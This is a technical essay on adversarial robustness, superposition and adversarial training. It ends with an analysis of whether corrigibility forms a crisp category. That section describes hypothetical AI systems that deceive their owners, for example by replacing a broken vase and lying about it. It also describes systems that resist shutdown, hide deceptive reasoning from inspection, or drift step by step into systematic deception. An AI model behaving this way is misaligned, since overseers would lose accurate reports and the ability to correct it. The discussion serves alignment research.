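Gorton and Lewis did not explain why adversarial training should reduce superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposes that it makes the network drop non-robust features, so there are fewer to store. The study used the same kind of toy network but multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6, to make them strong, and the values of the other 70 by 0.2, to make them weak. At all four levels of feature activity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, the ordinary network dropped none.

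The set-up makes the perfect match almost inevitable. When each feature is active a tenth of the time, the attack budget is about 1, while an active weak feature has a value of about 0.19. The attacker can easily overwhelm any weak feature, so storing one is of little use. The study also covered only levels of activity at which adversarial training consistently drops more features than ordinary training.

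"Non-robust" also means something different here. The toy network has no labels to predict, so its weak features are not "useful" in the 2019 sense. The experiment shows how dropping weak features can reduce superposition, but it provides little evidence that adversarially trained image classifiers do the same.

### Predicting an attack from the network's geometry

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which attacks superposition should produce and then checked whether real attacks matched. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one category, and the correct answer is the category with the most total evidence. They could therefore calculate whether any change to an input also changed the correct answer.

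Their network multiplies the input by a matrix W to get a small number of internal values, then scores each category c by how far those values extend along a direction w_c. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the score of category t gains on the score of category s by

$$(w_t - w_s)^{T}\, W\delta$$

For a given L2 budget, this gain is largest when δ points in the same direction as

$$W^{T}(w_t - w_s)$$

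The formula gives the attacker's best change for each input value, including those that are evidence for neither s nor t. If no directions overlapped, the attacker would gain nothing by changing those values.

Projected gradient descent, which doesn't use the formula, found nearly the same changes. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual attacks, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction, was 0.97 with 6 categories in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 categories in 30 dimensions. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, it kept the categories' directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

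The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs for different categories were unrelated, networks with different random starting points arranged the categories differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain categories tended to appear together in a fixed pattern, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Data can cause transfer without containing any fragile pattern, by leading networks to store their features in similar ways. This weakens transfer as evidence that non-robust features come from the data, because similar arrangements would also produce it.

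Results on real pictures were more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the final scores. An attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also shifted the scores for unrelated categories such as horse and ship. The overlaps between category directions predicted these shifts well (a correlation of 0.89) when the narrow layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten categories. With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy against 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one.

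A network without a narrow layer can also use few dimensions. When the researchers increased weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. At the lower weight decay settings, overlap between category directions explains little about an attack's side effects, although features in earlier layers may still interfere.

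Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that every vulnerable network has it. The support vector machine in Tsipras and colleagues' experiment is a counterexample to the stronger claim. It has no hidden layer in which to store features, yet it failed almost completely under attack. Either fragile data or superposition can therefore make a classifier vulnerable on its own. It is still an open question how much each contributes in a network trained on photographs.

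### How superposition could explain the relabelling result

Any explanation based on the network has to account for the student networks that learned real categories from wrongly labelled pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial changes contain interfering mixtures of useful features, but did not test this.

When an attack pushes a picture of a dog towards "frog", it strengthens every feature whose direction overlaps with the frog direction in the first network. Some of these features occur in real frogs, while others only share space with frog features in the network. A student that trains on many such pictures learns to link the whole mixture with the label "frog". Real frogs have some of the features in the mixture, so the student recognises some real frogs.

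It would also help if the student arranged its features much as the first network did, because the mixture would push the student's internal outputs in roughly the same direction as a real frog does. The student could then recognise frogs even if most of the mixture had nothing to do with them.

This account might also explain Nakkiran's adversarial bugs. His method would favour overlaps specific to the attacked network, so a student network that arranges its features differently should learn almost nothing about the target category, which is what he found. If this is right, "features" and "bugs" could both come from interference, and differ in how many networks share the overlaps involved. But none of the superposition studies repeated the relabelling experiment, so for now this explanation is only plausible.

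### An experiment that would separate the three explanations

The relabelling experiment could distinguish the explanations if researchers varied the first network, which they use to alter the pictures, and kept the photographs, the budget and the students' training the same. In one version, they would remove superposition from the first network without changing its task or accuracy. In another, they would train it for a different task without changing its superposition.

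| Main source of fragile features | First network without superposition | First network trained for another task |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Small changes still fool it, and students still learn from them | Students still learn the true categories |
| Training task | Small changes still fool it, and students still learn from them | Students learn much less |
| Network | Small changes mostly stop working | Students still learn the true categories |

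Li and colleagues altered ordinary photographs to carry a contrastive network's fragile features, then trained a supervised student on them. The student scored 22.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.3% for one trained on the random-target set that Ilyas and colleagues made from a supervised network. This suggests that the training task matters, although the two studies altered their pictures in different ways.

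Nobody can yet run the other version in full, because nobody knows how to remove superposition from a trained image classifier. Stevinson and colleagues' narrow layers are a partial substitute because they let researchers add superposition in a known place. Their ResNet-50 versions suit the comparison better than the vision transformers, since their accuracy stayed fairly steady as the layer narrowed. If a narrower layer made the network easier to fool but its adversarial examples taught students no more about real categories, the extra vulnerability would come from the network itself, and the patterns that students learn from would have to come from somewhere else.

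## How adversarial training changes what a classifier relies on

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a classifier rely less on fragile features, whatever their source. It works fairly well on photographs, but it usually lowers accuracy somewhat and protects mainly against the kinds of change that developers chose in advance.

### The training objective

Unlike ordinary training, adversarial training looks for parameters θ that give a low average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture:

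$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In each round, projected gradient descent searches for the change δ that raises the loss most (the "max"), and the training program then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered pictures (the "min"). The next round attacks the updated network, so memorising the last round's changes is not enough to keep the loss low.

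Nobody has to identify the fragile features in advance. In the earlier worked example, a classifier could use a clear cue or the average of 1,000 noisy pixels, and an attacker could shift every value by 0.2. Suppose the classifier gives these features positive weights w₁ and w₂. With the simple loss used there, and leaving out the constant, the two kinds of training minimise

$$\text{ordinary: } -0.90\,w_1 - 0.95\,w_2 \qquad\qquad \text{adversarial: } -0.70\,w_1 + 0.95\,w_2$$

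In ordinary training, putting weight on either feature lowers the loss, and weight on the pixel average lowers it slightly more. In adversarial training, any weight on the pixel average raises the loss, so its best weight is zero.

The loss splits so neatly only because the two features use different values in the picture. In a real network, one change affects many features at once, and the attack targets their combined effect on the answer. Ilyas and colleagues accordingly describe adversarial training as preventing a classifier from learning a useful but non-robust combination of features. (In toy networks, it also reduces superposition.)

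Searching for the worst change makes training require much more computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training step with the usual ten attack steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that starting with a period of ordinary training can cut the total computation by 8% to 25%.

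### Two ways to measure distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed adversarial training in a case simple enough for exact mathematics. There are two equally common categories, y = +1 and y = −1, and the inputs in each follow a bell curve:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu,\ \Sigma)$$

The mean is μ for one category and −μ for the other. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the values vary within a category and how much they vary together. Ordinary training here estimates μ and Σ from the data, and the resulting classifier outputs the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the values vary independently, each value's weight is its mean divided by its variance. A value that hardly varies within a category can therefore get a large weight even if its mean is small.

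The classifier in effect measures distance in standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance), while the attacker's budget limits straight-line (L2) distance. In a direction where the data vary very little, a small L2 step can span many standard deviations. Ilyas and colleagues identify this mismatch with the existence of non-robust features.

Suppose an input has two values, with means of ±(1, 0.2) and variances of 1 and 0.01. Each weight is the mean divided by the variance, or 1/1 = 1 and 0.2/0.01 = 20, so the classifier uses the sign of x₁ + 20x₂. For the positive category, this score has a mean of 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5 and a variance of 1 + 400 × 0.01 = 5. The mean is 2.24 standard deviations above zero, so the accuracy is 98.7%.

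Suppose an attacker can change the input by an L2 distance of 0.25. The most damaging change is almost entirely to the second value and lowers the score by 0.25 × √(1² + 20²), or about 5.01. That cancels the mean score, so accuracy falls to about 50%, no better than guessing. A classifier that used only the first value would start at 84.1% accuracy and fall only to 77.3%, because an attack of the same size would lower its mean score from 1 to 0.75.

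Adversarial training ends up between these two classifiers. Ilyas and colleagues proved, for budgets up to some limit and with a slightly simplified objective, that it still learns the true means but replaces the covariance Σ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents the attacker's straight-line measure of distance, and 1/λ is zero without an attacker and grows with the attacker's budget. The formula combines the data's geometry with this measure, so the classifier acts as if the second value were much noisier than it is. The theorem gives only rough bounds on λ for a given budget, so the table uses two illustrative values.

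| Classifier | Weight on second value (first = 1) | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20 | 98.7% | 49.9% |
| Blend, 1/λ = 0.01 | 7.8 | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Blend, 1/λ = 0.1 | 1.7 | 90.8% | 79.8% |
| Straight-line distance only | 0.2 | 85.1% | 78.4% |
| First value only | 0 | 84.1% | 77.3% |

The first step down lowers ordinary accuracy by less than one point and raises accuracy under attack by 18 points. Among classifiers that use a weighted sum, the most robust one gives the second value a weight of about 1.2 rather than dropping it, and keeps 80.0% accuracy under attack. A small weight on a fragile feature can still help because an L2 attacker can make only a limited total change, so changing one value more means changing the other less.

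Another of their theorems concerns which data make ordinary training most vulnerable. In this version the attacker has no fixed budget but pays a price C for larger changes. If the values are independent, a value with variance σ² adds

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{C\sigma^2-1}\right)^2-1$$

to the loss under attack. With C = 200, the first value in the example adds about 0.01 and the second adds 3. If we spread the same total variance evenly over both values, they would add about 0.04 together. For a given total, an even spread is the least vulnerable arrangement, because the two measures of distance then agree up to a constant factor.

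The model also helps explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to look more like recognisable objects when drawn as pictures. In the example, the ordinary classifier is most sensitive to changes at 76 degrees to the line between the two means. With 1/λ = 0.1, the angle is 49 degrees, so the change that most affects the answer looks more like a change from one category to the other. Ilyas and colleagues proved this kind of improvement for the worst-case choice of means.

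They conclude that adversarial training is best seen as imposing a prior, a preference among features that comes from people rather than the data. This preference need not reduce accuracy. They describe a similar data source for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile one. Whether accuracy and robustness trade off depends on whether the robust features alone are enough to tell the categories apart.

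### Accuracy and robustness in practice

On standard photograph datasets, robust models have nearly always had lower ordinary accuracy than ordinarily trained ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinarily trained models with 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that grades classifiers with AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust model in each of the leaderboard's four contests. The last column gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy across all robust models for which Bunzel found a published figure for an ordinarily trained network of exactly the same design.

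| Contest | Ordinary accuracy of leader | Robust accuracy of leader | Average accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 categories, and both columns of accuracy are much lower for it. The accuracy losses are rough estimates because the ordinary figures come from published work with varying training methods. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity contest used extra training data, which may hide some of the loss.

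Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) notes that robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 44% to 71% in six years. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024, and the top model on the leaderboard, at 75.28%, is from the same year. As of July 2026, Bunzel found no newer model there.

ImageNet has more room for improvement through scale. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large network adversarially on pictures from the web and then on ImageNet. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy, nearly nine points above the RobustBench leader. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 83.9%, slightly better than the median ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison (82.6%), though well below the best (91.0%). The loss in ordinary accuracy is therefore not fixed, at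 least for someone with that much data and computing power.

To see how much scale could improve robustness on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% robust accuracy. The researchers estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which would keep 25,000 leading chips of the time running for about 3,000 years. This estimate assumes the methods of 2024, and the researchers expect better algorithms and network designs to matter more than scale.

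People's accuracy on attacked pictures also levels off near 90%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people pictures that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to many viewers. On pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the budget of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to alter what a person sees, though researchers had treated it as too small to do so. A network marked wrong on such a picture may be labeling it as people would, so a robust accuracy of 100% is the wrong target.

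### Robustness to other changes

In the 2019 *Distill* discussion, two researchers objected that adversarial training replaces one set of superficial patterns with another. They saw adversarial examples as a special case of a familiar problem, in which a model relies on correlations that stop holding when the data change. One of their examples was the networks that reached 50% on ImageNet using only fine detail nearly invisible to people.

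In tests with image changes of different coarseness, adversarial training made networks more resistant to changes in fine and medium detail but less resistant to coarse ones. On foggy images, where the fog alters large areas smoothly, it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. This is probably because adversarial training permits only small changes to each pixel, which pushes the network to rely on broad patterns of light and dark, and fog disturbs those patterns far more than such small changes can.

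Engstrom and colleagues, replying for Ilyas's team, agreed that changes limited by a norm are a very small part of what classifiers should withstand. They argued that a wider set of changes would expose more non-robust features. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the theory, but in it they concede that high robust accuracy is weak evidence that a classifier can handle fog.

Adversarial training can make networks better or worse at handling ordinary corruptions, depending on the pictures and the corruption. It helped in four of the five medical collections that Mouton and colleagues tested. Other deliberate attacks are a more consistent problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which robustness to the worst of them was below random guessing.

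### Do robust classifiers draw the boundary where people do?

Changes made to fool a robust network often look meaningful to people, which suggests that robust networks use more human-like features. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether these networks' category boundaries are human-like too. They generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed. For example, one network might answer "lion" and the other "container ship". Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels.

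Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed around it. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The design guarantees that the classifiers average close to 50%, because whenever one classifier of a pair agrees with a person, the other disagrees. But a classifier with human-like boundaries would have done much better than the others, and none did.

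A fairer comparison used 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. Their classifications matched participants' 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were generated to mix two categories and the researchers selected ones that robust networks classified differently. Still, people found most of the pictures fairly easy to classify, and the networks' resistance to small changes did not make them classify the pictures the same way people did.

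### Large vision-language models

Models that describe pictures in words are still vulnerable to subtle changes in those pictures. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report that such changes made GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give descriptions that matched a different picture in up to 97%, 85% and 70% of cases, respectively.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy required a similarity score of only 0.3 out of 1. The strongest attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded in 3.3% to 15.0% of cases against three models that reason before answering, with a threshold of 0.9. The attacks and models also differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies,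 but the results don't suggest that scale alone had removed the weakness.

Much of the vulnerability comes from the vision encoder, the network that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA, an open model, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. With its standard encoder, accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 54.6% to zero. With an encoder adversarially trained on a very large set of captioned pictures, accuracy was 51.9% on ordinary pictures and 25.9% under attack. Adversarially training the parts after the encoder raised accuracy under attack to 30.2%.

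The same later training did not work with the standard encoder. Accuracy dropped to 36.5% on ordinary pictures and stayed at zero under attack. The language model probably cannot recover information that a fragile encoder has distorted, so adversarial training has to be applied to the part of the system where the fragile features arise.

### Someone has to choose the changes

Every version of adversarial training depends on Δ(x), the set of changes to a picture x that the training objective covers. Someone must specify in advance, for each picture, which changes leave its category the same. Training then pushes the network to give the same answer throughout that set, whether or not the set was chosen correctly.

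If the set of allowed changes is too narrow, the network gets no training against changes that people would ignore, such as fog. If it is too wide, the network learns to ignore differences that matter, and is penalised for changing its label when a horse no longer looks like one. If the attacker in the two-value example were limited by Mahalanobis distance instead of L2 distance, the ordinary classifier would remain the best choice, and adversarial training would not lower the weight of 20. The right measure depends on what people count as the same thing, so it cannot be determined from the data alone.

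People can at least check whether an altered photograph still shows the same object. Even so, researchers used a perturbation limit of 8/255 for years before Bartoldson and colleagues measured how often changes within that limit alter what people see.

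## Whether corrigibility is a crisp category and what a gap between classes guarantees

It is much harder to judge which changes leave a category the same for AI behaviour than for photographs, but Paul Christiano has argued that a gap naturally separates corrigible behaviour from incorrigible behaviour. If so, a classifier might learn the distinction easily, though not necessarily reliably. There are now exact results about what a gap does and doesn't guarantee.

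Christiano made the argument in a 2022 comment on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, a post in which AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged readers to write down principles for corrigible systems. Christiano doubted that a long list of rules such as "shuts down when asked" would help, and described the idea behind the word that he considered useful.

### The broken vase

Suppose an AI system breaks a valuable vase while cleaning someone's house. Christiano considers four things it might do next:

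| Behaviour | Owner's rating | Rating if the owner knew everything |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the owner | Good | Best |
| Clear up the pieces and say nothing | Worse | Worse |
| Hide the evidence carelessly and deny everything if asked | Bad | Bad |
| Put an identical vase in its place and keep up an elaborate lie | Best of all | Worst |

The owner would hate perfect concealment of the damage if she understood it. But she sees an intact vase and a clean house, so she rates it even higher than an honest report. Highly rated behaviour therefore falls into two groups, one near full honesty and one near perfect concealment. Partial concealment falls between them, and she rates it badly because she catches it.

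Christiano finds the same pattern when an overseer asks a system to turn itself off. The system can comply, resist and fail, or resist so effectively that the overseer can no longer give it a low rating. The pattern also appears when an overseer uses tools to inspect a system's reasoning, because an attempt to hide deceptive thoughts looks bad if it is clumsy but fine if it succeeds.

In each case people try to regain information and control when they notice they are losing them. A small interference with their oversight fails and loses the system some approval, while a big enough one succeeds and gets the top rating. Because this gap comes from how the world works, the definition of "informed and in control" can stay fairly vague. An owner might not want to hear about every cheap vase, for example, but Christiano thinks such preferences affect what the system should do, not which group a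 behaviour belongs to.

He calls a distinction "crisp" if the space of cases has two disconnected parts, so it doesn't matter exactly where the line between them goes. He says many functions will then separate the parts, and one can learn a classifier relatively quickly. He thinks most of the work is in modelling the world and predicting which actions people would rate highly.

### Whether the groups stay separate in many dimensions

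The vase example arranges behaviour along a single line, from openness to perfect concealment. Real plans differ in many ways, and two groups that look separate along one dimension can be connected through another. For example, a straight line across both arms of a horseshoe crosses it in two separate places, but the horseshoe's bend connects them.

One commenter asked Christiano whether the groups would still be disconnected in a realistic space of plans. Possible connections included a system that can argue about philosophy, or one that is uncertain about what its operator wants. Another commenter thought that narrow passages between the groups were the main obstacle to a worst-case guarantee.

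A cleaning system might write a daily summary that leaves out trifles, which the owner appreciates. It could then leave out slightly more important things, always choosing ones she is unlikely to check. If no single step lowers her rating, the system can get from helpful brevity to systematic deception without passing through behavior she rates badly. Whether real overseers would miss every step is an empirical question. Christiano's point that people react when they notice small losses of control is a reason to expect that they would often catch one.

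Christiano conceded that he doesn't think anyone can write down a topology (a specification of which behaviours count as near one another) in which the two groups are disconnected. If someone could, he wrote, the problem would probably be solved. He defends the intuition, which he called a best guess, that the two groups get high ratings for fundamentally different reasons. The crispness of corrigibility is therefore a promising conjecture about behaviour, supported by examples but not proven.

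### The argument in four steps

For a classifier, the hopeful version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Among highly rated behaviours, the corrigible and the incorrigible ones form separate groups.
2. Many functions separate these groups.
3. A learner will therefore find one of them quickly.
4. The function it finds will be reliable on new cases.

Christiano asserts the first three, the first tentatively, but not the fourth. In the same comment, he considers exploiting the gap either by defining corrigibility with a measure that leaves a buffer between the groups or by hoping that gradient descent settles in the corrigible group and has trouble leaving it. He doesn't think either approach works robustly.

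Christiano's earlier writing points the same way. In 2018 he wrote that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough for powerful systems, because a rare failure could do irreversible damage. In an exchange that year, Yudkowsky predicted that functions learned from human labels would contain "squiggles", odd errors on typical-looking inputs like those that adversarial examples expose. Christiano replied that adversarial training would probably deal with them for image classifiers, given a large enough network and enough data. He also hoped that a system could avoid having to match a complicated boundary exactly by keeping a wide margin around catastrophic behaviour. He was proposing further training, not claiming that the first separator a learner finds would be good enough.

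The fourth step, which a reader might add, is the one that matters for safety. Whether it holds depends on what "new cases" means. If they come from the same source as the training cases, a classifier that separates clear groups will usually do well on them. If they are kinds of situation that the training data never included, we can't infer much from a gap between the groups. And if a person or a search process picks the cases because the classifier gets them wrong, the fourth step can fail completely even when the first three hold. The examples below are all failures of this last kind.

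### What a gap secures

A gap does guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Suppose every case in group A is at least a distance 2r from every case in group B, and let the classifier assign each input to the nearer group. If an attacker moves a case a from group A by some δ shorter than r, then

$$\text{dist}(a+\delta, A) \le \|\delta\| < r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{dist}(a+\delta, B) \ge 2r - \|\delta\| > r$$

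The altered case is still nearer to A, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. The same holds for B. This classifier makes no mistakes on either group, and no change smaller than r to a case in either group alters its answer.

That rules out the conflict between accuracy and robustness described in earlier sections. In the data source of Tsipras and colleagues, where the clear cue was right only 95% of the time, no classifier could be both very accurate and robust. When the gap is wider than twice the attacker's budget, one classifier can be both, and any loss of accuracy from adversarial training comes from the training method or the network.

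The guarantee requires a minimum distance between the classes, though, and two classes can be disconnected without having one. For example, the numbers below 1 and the numbers above 1 are disconnected, but a number in one group can be arbitrarily close to a number in the other. The way we measure distance also has to match the changes an attacker can make. Researchers can use the L2 norm as a rough measure for photographs, but there is no agreed measure of how far apart two plans are.

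A gap also makes consistent labels possible. If no case belongs to both groups or lies between them, careful judges who know all the facts should agree. But the owner of the vase doesn't know all the facts, so she would label the perfect replacement as good behaviour every time. Her ratings alone would put both groups on the same side, so separating them requires labels from someone who knows what happened.

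The nearest-group classifier depends on every case in both groups, but a learner has only examples. If every case lies within a distance s of some training example from its own group, then a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest training example withstands changes of up to r − s/2. This is close to r when the examples are dense enough to make s small. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that can take more examples than anyone could collect, unless the cases cluster tightly.

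### Why many separators make the learned one harder to trust

Many functions separate the classes, which makes learning fast. Having so many is also part of why the fourth step fails, because they all fit the training data equally well.

As an extreme example, suppose each input has 3,072 values, like a CIFAR-10 picture. The first value is +1 for one category and −1 for the other, and the remaining 3,071 values are always zero. A linear classifier separates the categories perfectly as long as it gives the first value a positive weight. Its other weights can be anything, since they multiply zeros.

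Under attack they matter a great deal. If the weights are w, the smallest L2 change that moves an input to the decision boundary has length

$$\frac{w_1}{\|w\|}$$

This value is 1 when the first weight is 1 and the rest are zero, which is the best any classifier can do here. It is about 0.036, 28 times smaller, when the first weight is 1 and all the others are 0.5 or −0.5. Both classifiers are right on every ordinary input and give these inputs exactly the same scores.

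Ordinary training won't repair the second classifier quickly. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input value it multiplies, so the 3,071 useless weights stay where they started. The first weight keeps growing under the usual losses, which slowly makes the others matter less. A classifier that started with all its weights at zero would be perfectly robust from the first step. So the separator we get depends on the starting weights and the length of training, which have nothing to do with the categories.

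If the two groups came close together from every direction, few functions would fit the examples. Learning would take longer, but the result would have to follow the true boundary much more closely. With a wide gap, more functions fit, so there is less to learn, but the examples also constrain the classifier less on inputs between and around the groups.

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran built a dataset with a very clear gap between the two classes. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and starts as either all white, with every pixel at +1, or all black, with every pixel at −1. Each pixel then gets random noise of at most 0.1, and one example in ten has the wrong label.

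Every pixel of a white square is at least 0.9, so changing each pixel by less than 0.9 can't make any of them negative. A classifier that adds up the pixels and takes the sign is therefore robust to any L-infinity perturbation smaller than 0.9.

Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all of the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test picture. That change is 90 times smaller than what the simple classifier withstands, and half a percent of the difference between black and white.

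Fitting the wrong labels at all explains part of this. Two white squares never differ by more than 0.2 in any pixel. If the network has learned to classify one mislabelled white square as "black", an attacker can turn any other white square into that one by changing each pixel by at most 0.2. So no network that fits the wrong labels can come near 0.9. The drop from 0.2 to 0.01 depends on how the network bends its boundary to fit about 1,000 wrong labels.

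Nakkiran says both kinds of noise are essential. Without pixel noise, all white squares would be identical, and no function could label some of them differently. The wrong labels are needed because they create the exceptions for a classifier to fit.

When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. It apparently learned the right boundary first, then distorted it while fitting every label. This is encouraging because early stopping is easy, but it requires knowing when to stop. Accuracy on the noisy training labels doesn't show when, since it keeps improving while robustness gets worse.

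These fragile answers reflect no predictive pattern in the data, so they are bugs in the sense of the 2019 debate, like Nakkiran's non-transferable examples. The categories are perfectly clear, and the fragility comes from fitting mistaken labels too closely. Overseers also make occasional mistakes about clear cases, so a classifier trained on their judgements could be fragile in the same way.

### A robust answer that ordinary training passes over

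A classifier can be fragile even when every training label is correct, as in the data source mentioned earlier, for which Ilyas and colleagues say a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Ordinary training on that data still gives weight to a second input value that predicts the category but is easy to reverse. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore that value without losing accuracy.

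Their 2019 paper shows this only as a drawing, but we can put numbers on a similar case. In the positive category, the first value is spread evenly between 1 and 9, and the second evenly between 0.05 and 0.15. The negative category has the same ranges with the signs reversed. Either value alone identifies the category without error, and the two categories are at least 2 apart.

Suppose training fits the mean and variance of each value, as in the bell-curve model of the previous section. The first value has a mean of 5 and a variance of 5.33, so its weight is about 0.94. The second has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.00083, so its weight is 120. (A linear classifier trained to minimise squared error gives the same ratio.)

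| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after an L2 change of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of 0.94x₁ + 120x₂ | 100% | 0% |
| Sign of x₁ | 100% | 100% |

The highest score a positive input can reach is 0.94 × 9 + 120 × 0.15, or about 26.4. Lowering the second value by 0.25 subtracts 30, so the attack reverses every answer. The classifier that uses only the first value withstands any change smaller than 1.

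Ilyas and colleagues write that training with any standard loss function will produce the fragile classifier, which seems too strong for an L2 budget. The logistic loss, probably the most common choice for two categories, never quite reaches its minimum on data that a line can separate, and a linear classifier trained on it keeps moving very slowly towards the line with the widest margin. In this example, the second value would end up with only a twentieth of the first one's weight, and the classifier would withstand changes up to about 1. Ordinary training would therefore find the robust classifier in principle, though in practice people stop long before that.

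### Proofs for separated clusters

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that training drives one simple type of neural network towards narrow margins, so a gap between classes and long training do not guarantee a wide margin.

The networks have one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise (a ReLU neuron). The training examples have d values each and length √d. Any two are nearly at right angles, so they are far apart, at a distance of roughly √(2d).

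A robust network for such data is easy to build. Each example gets its own neuron, with a constant negative enough that the neuron outputs zero on all the other examples. Changing the network's answer then requires moving the input by a distance of the order of √d, which is the best possible.

Training leads somewhere else. Earlier work had shown that if training with the logistic loss takes very small steps and gets every example right, the direction of the parameters θ approaches a stationary point of

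$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every example } i$$

The goal is to find the smallest parameters that still give every example a clear score, where N is the network's output. For a linear classifier, small parameters are equivalent to a wide margin between the inputs. Vardi and colleagues proved that this equivalence fails for these networks and that every stationary point is fragile. With m examples divided fairly evenly between the categories, a change of the order of √(d/m) flips the answer on all of them.

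A set of 100 examples, 50 in each category, shows why. Each example has 10,000 values and is exactly at right angles to the others. Every example has length 100, so any two are about 141 apart. We can compare the robust network with a two-neuron network, in which one neuron responds to the sum of the positive examples and the other to the sum of the negative ones.

| Network | L2 change needed to flip an answer | Size of parameters, ½‖θ‖² |
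|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example | 70.7 | 100 |
| Two summing neurons | 10 | 0.14 |

Both networks give every example a score of exactly +1 or −1, but the second does so with far smaller parameters, which training favours. The second network is easy to attack because it responds to all 100 directions. To flip a positive example, an attacker subtracts a hundredth of every positive example and adds a hundredth of every negative one. Each of these pieces has length 1, and they are at right angles to each other, so their sum has length only 10. The robust network responds to almost none of these pieces.

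The trained networks in the theorem may differ from this one, but they share its weakness. Adding neurons or starting from different parameters doesn't help. The same change works on every example and on every network that such training might reach, so the theorem also predicts transfer.

The result has a serious limitation. It covers only the training examples, and it requires fewer of them than there are input values. (Vardi and colleagues extended it to larger datasets if only a limited number of examples sit exactly at the minimum score, and in their experiments the same small change fooled networks on much larger datasets too.)

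Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed most of this limitation in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data form k clusters, each with a single label, and the cluster centres are far apart and nearly at right angles to each other. They chose separated clusters because without separation no robust classifier would exist, and the failure to find one could hardly be attributed to training.

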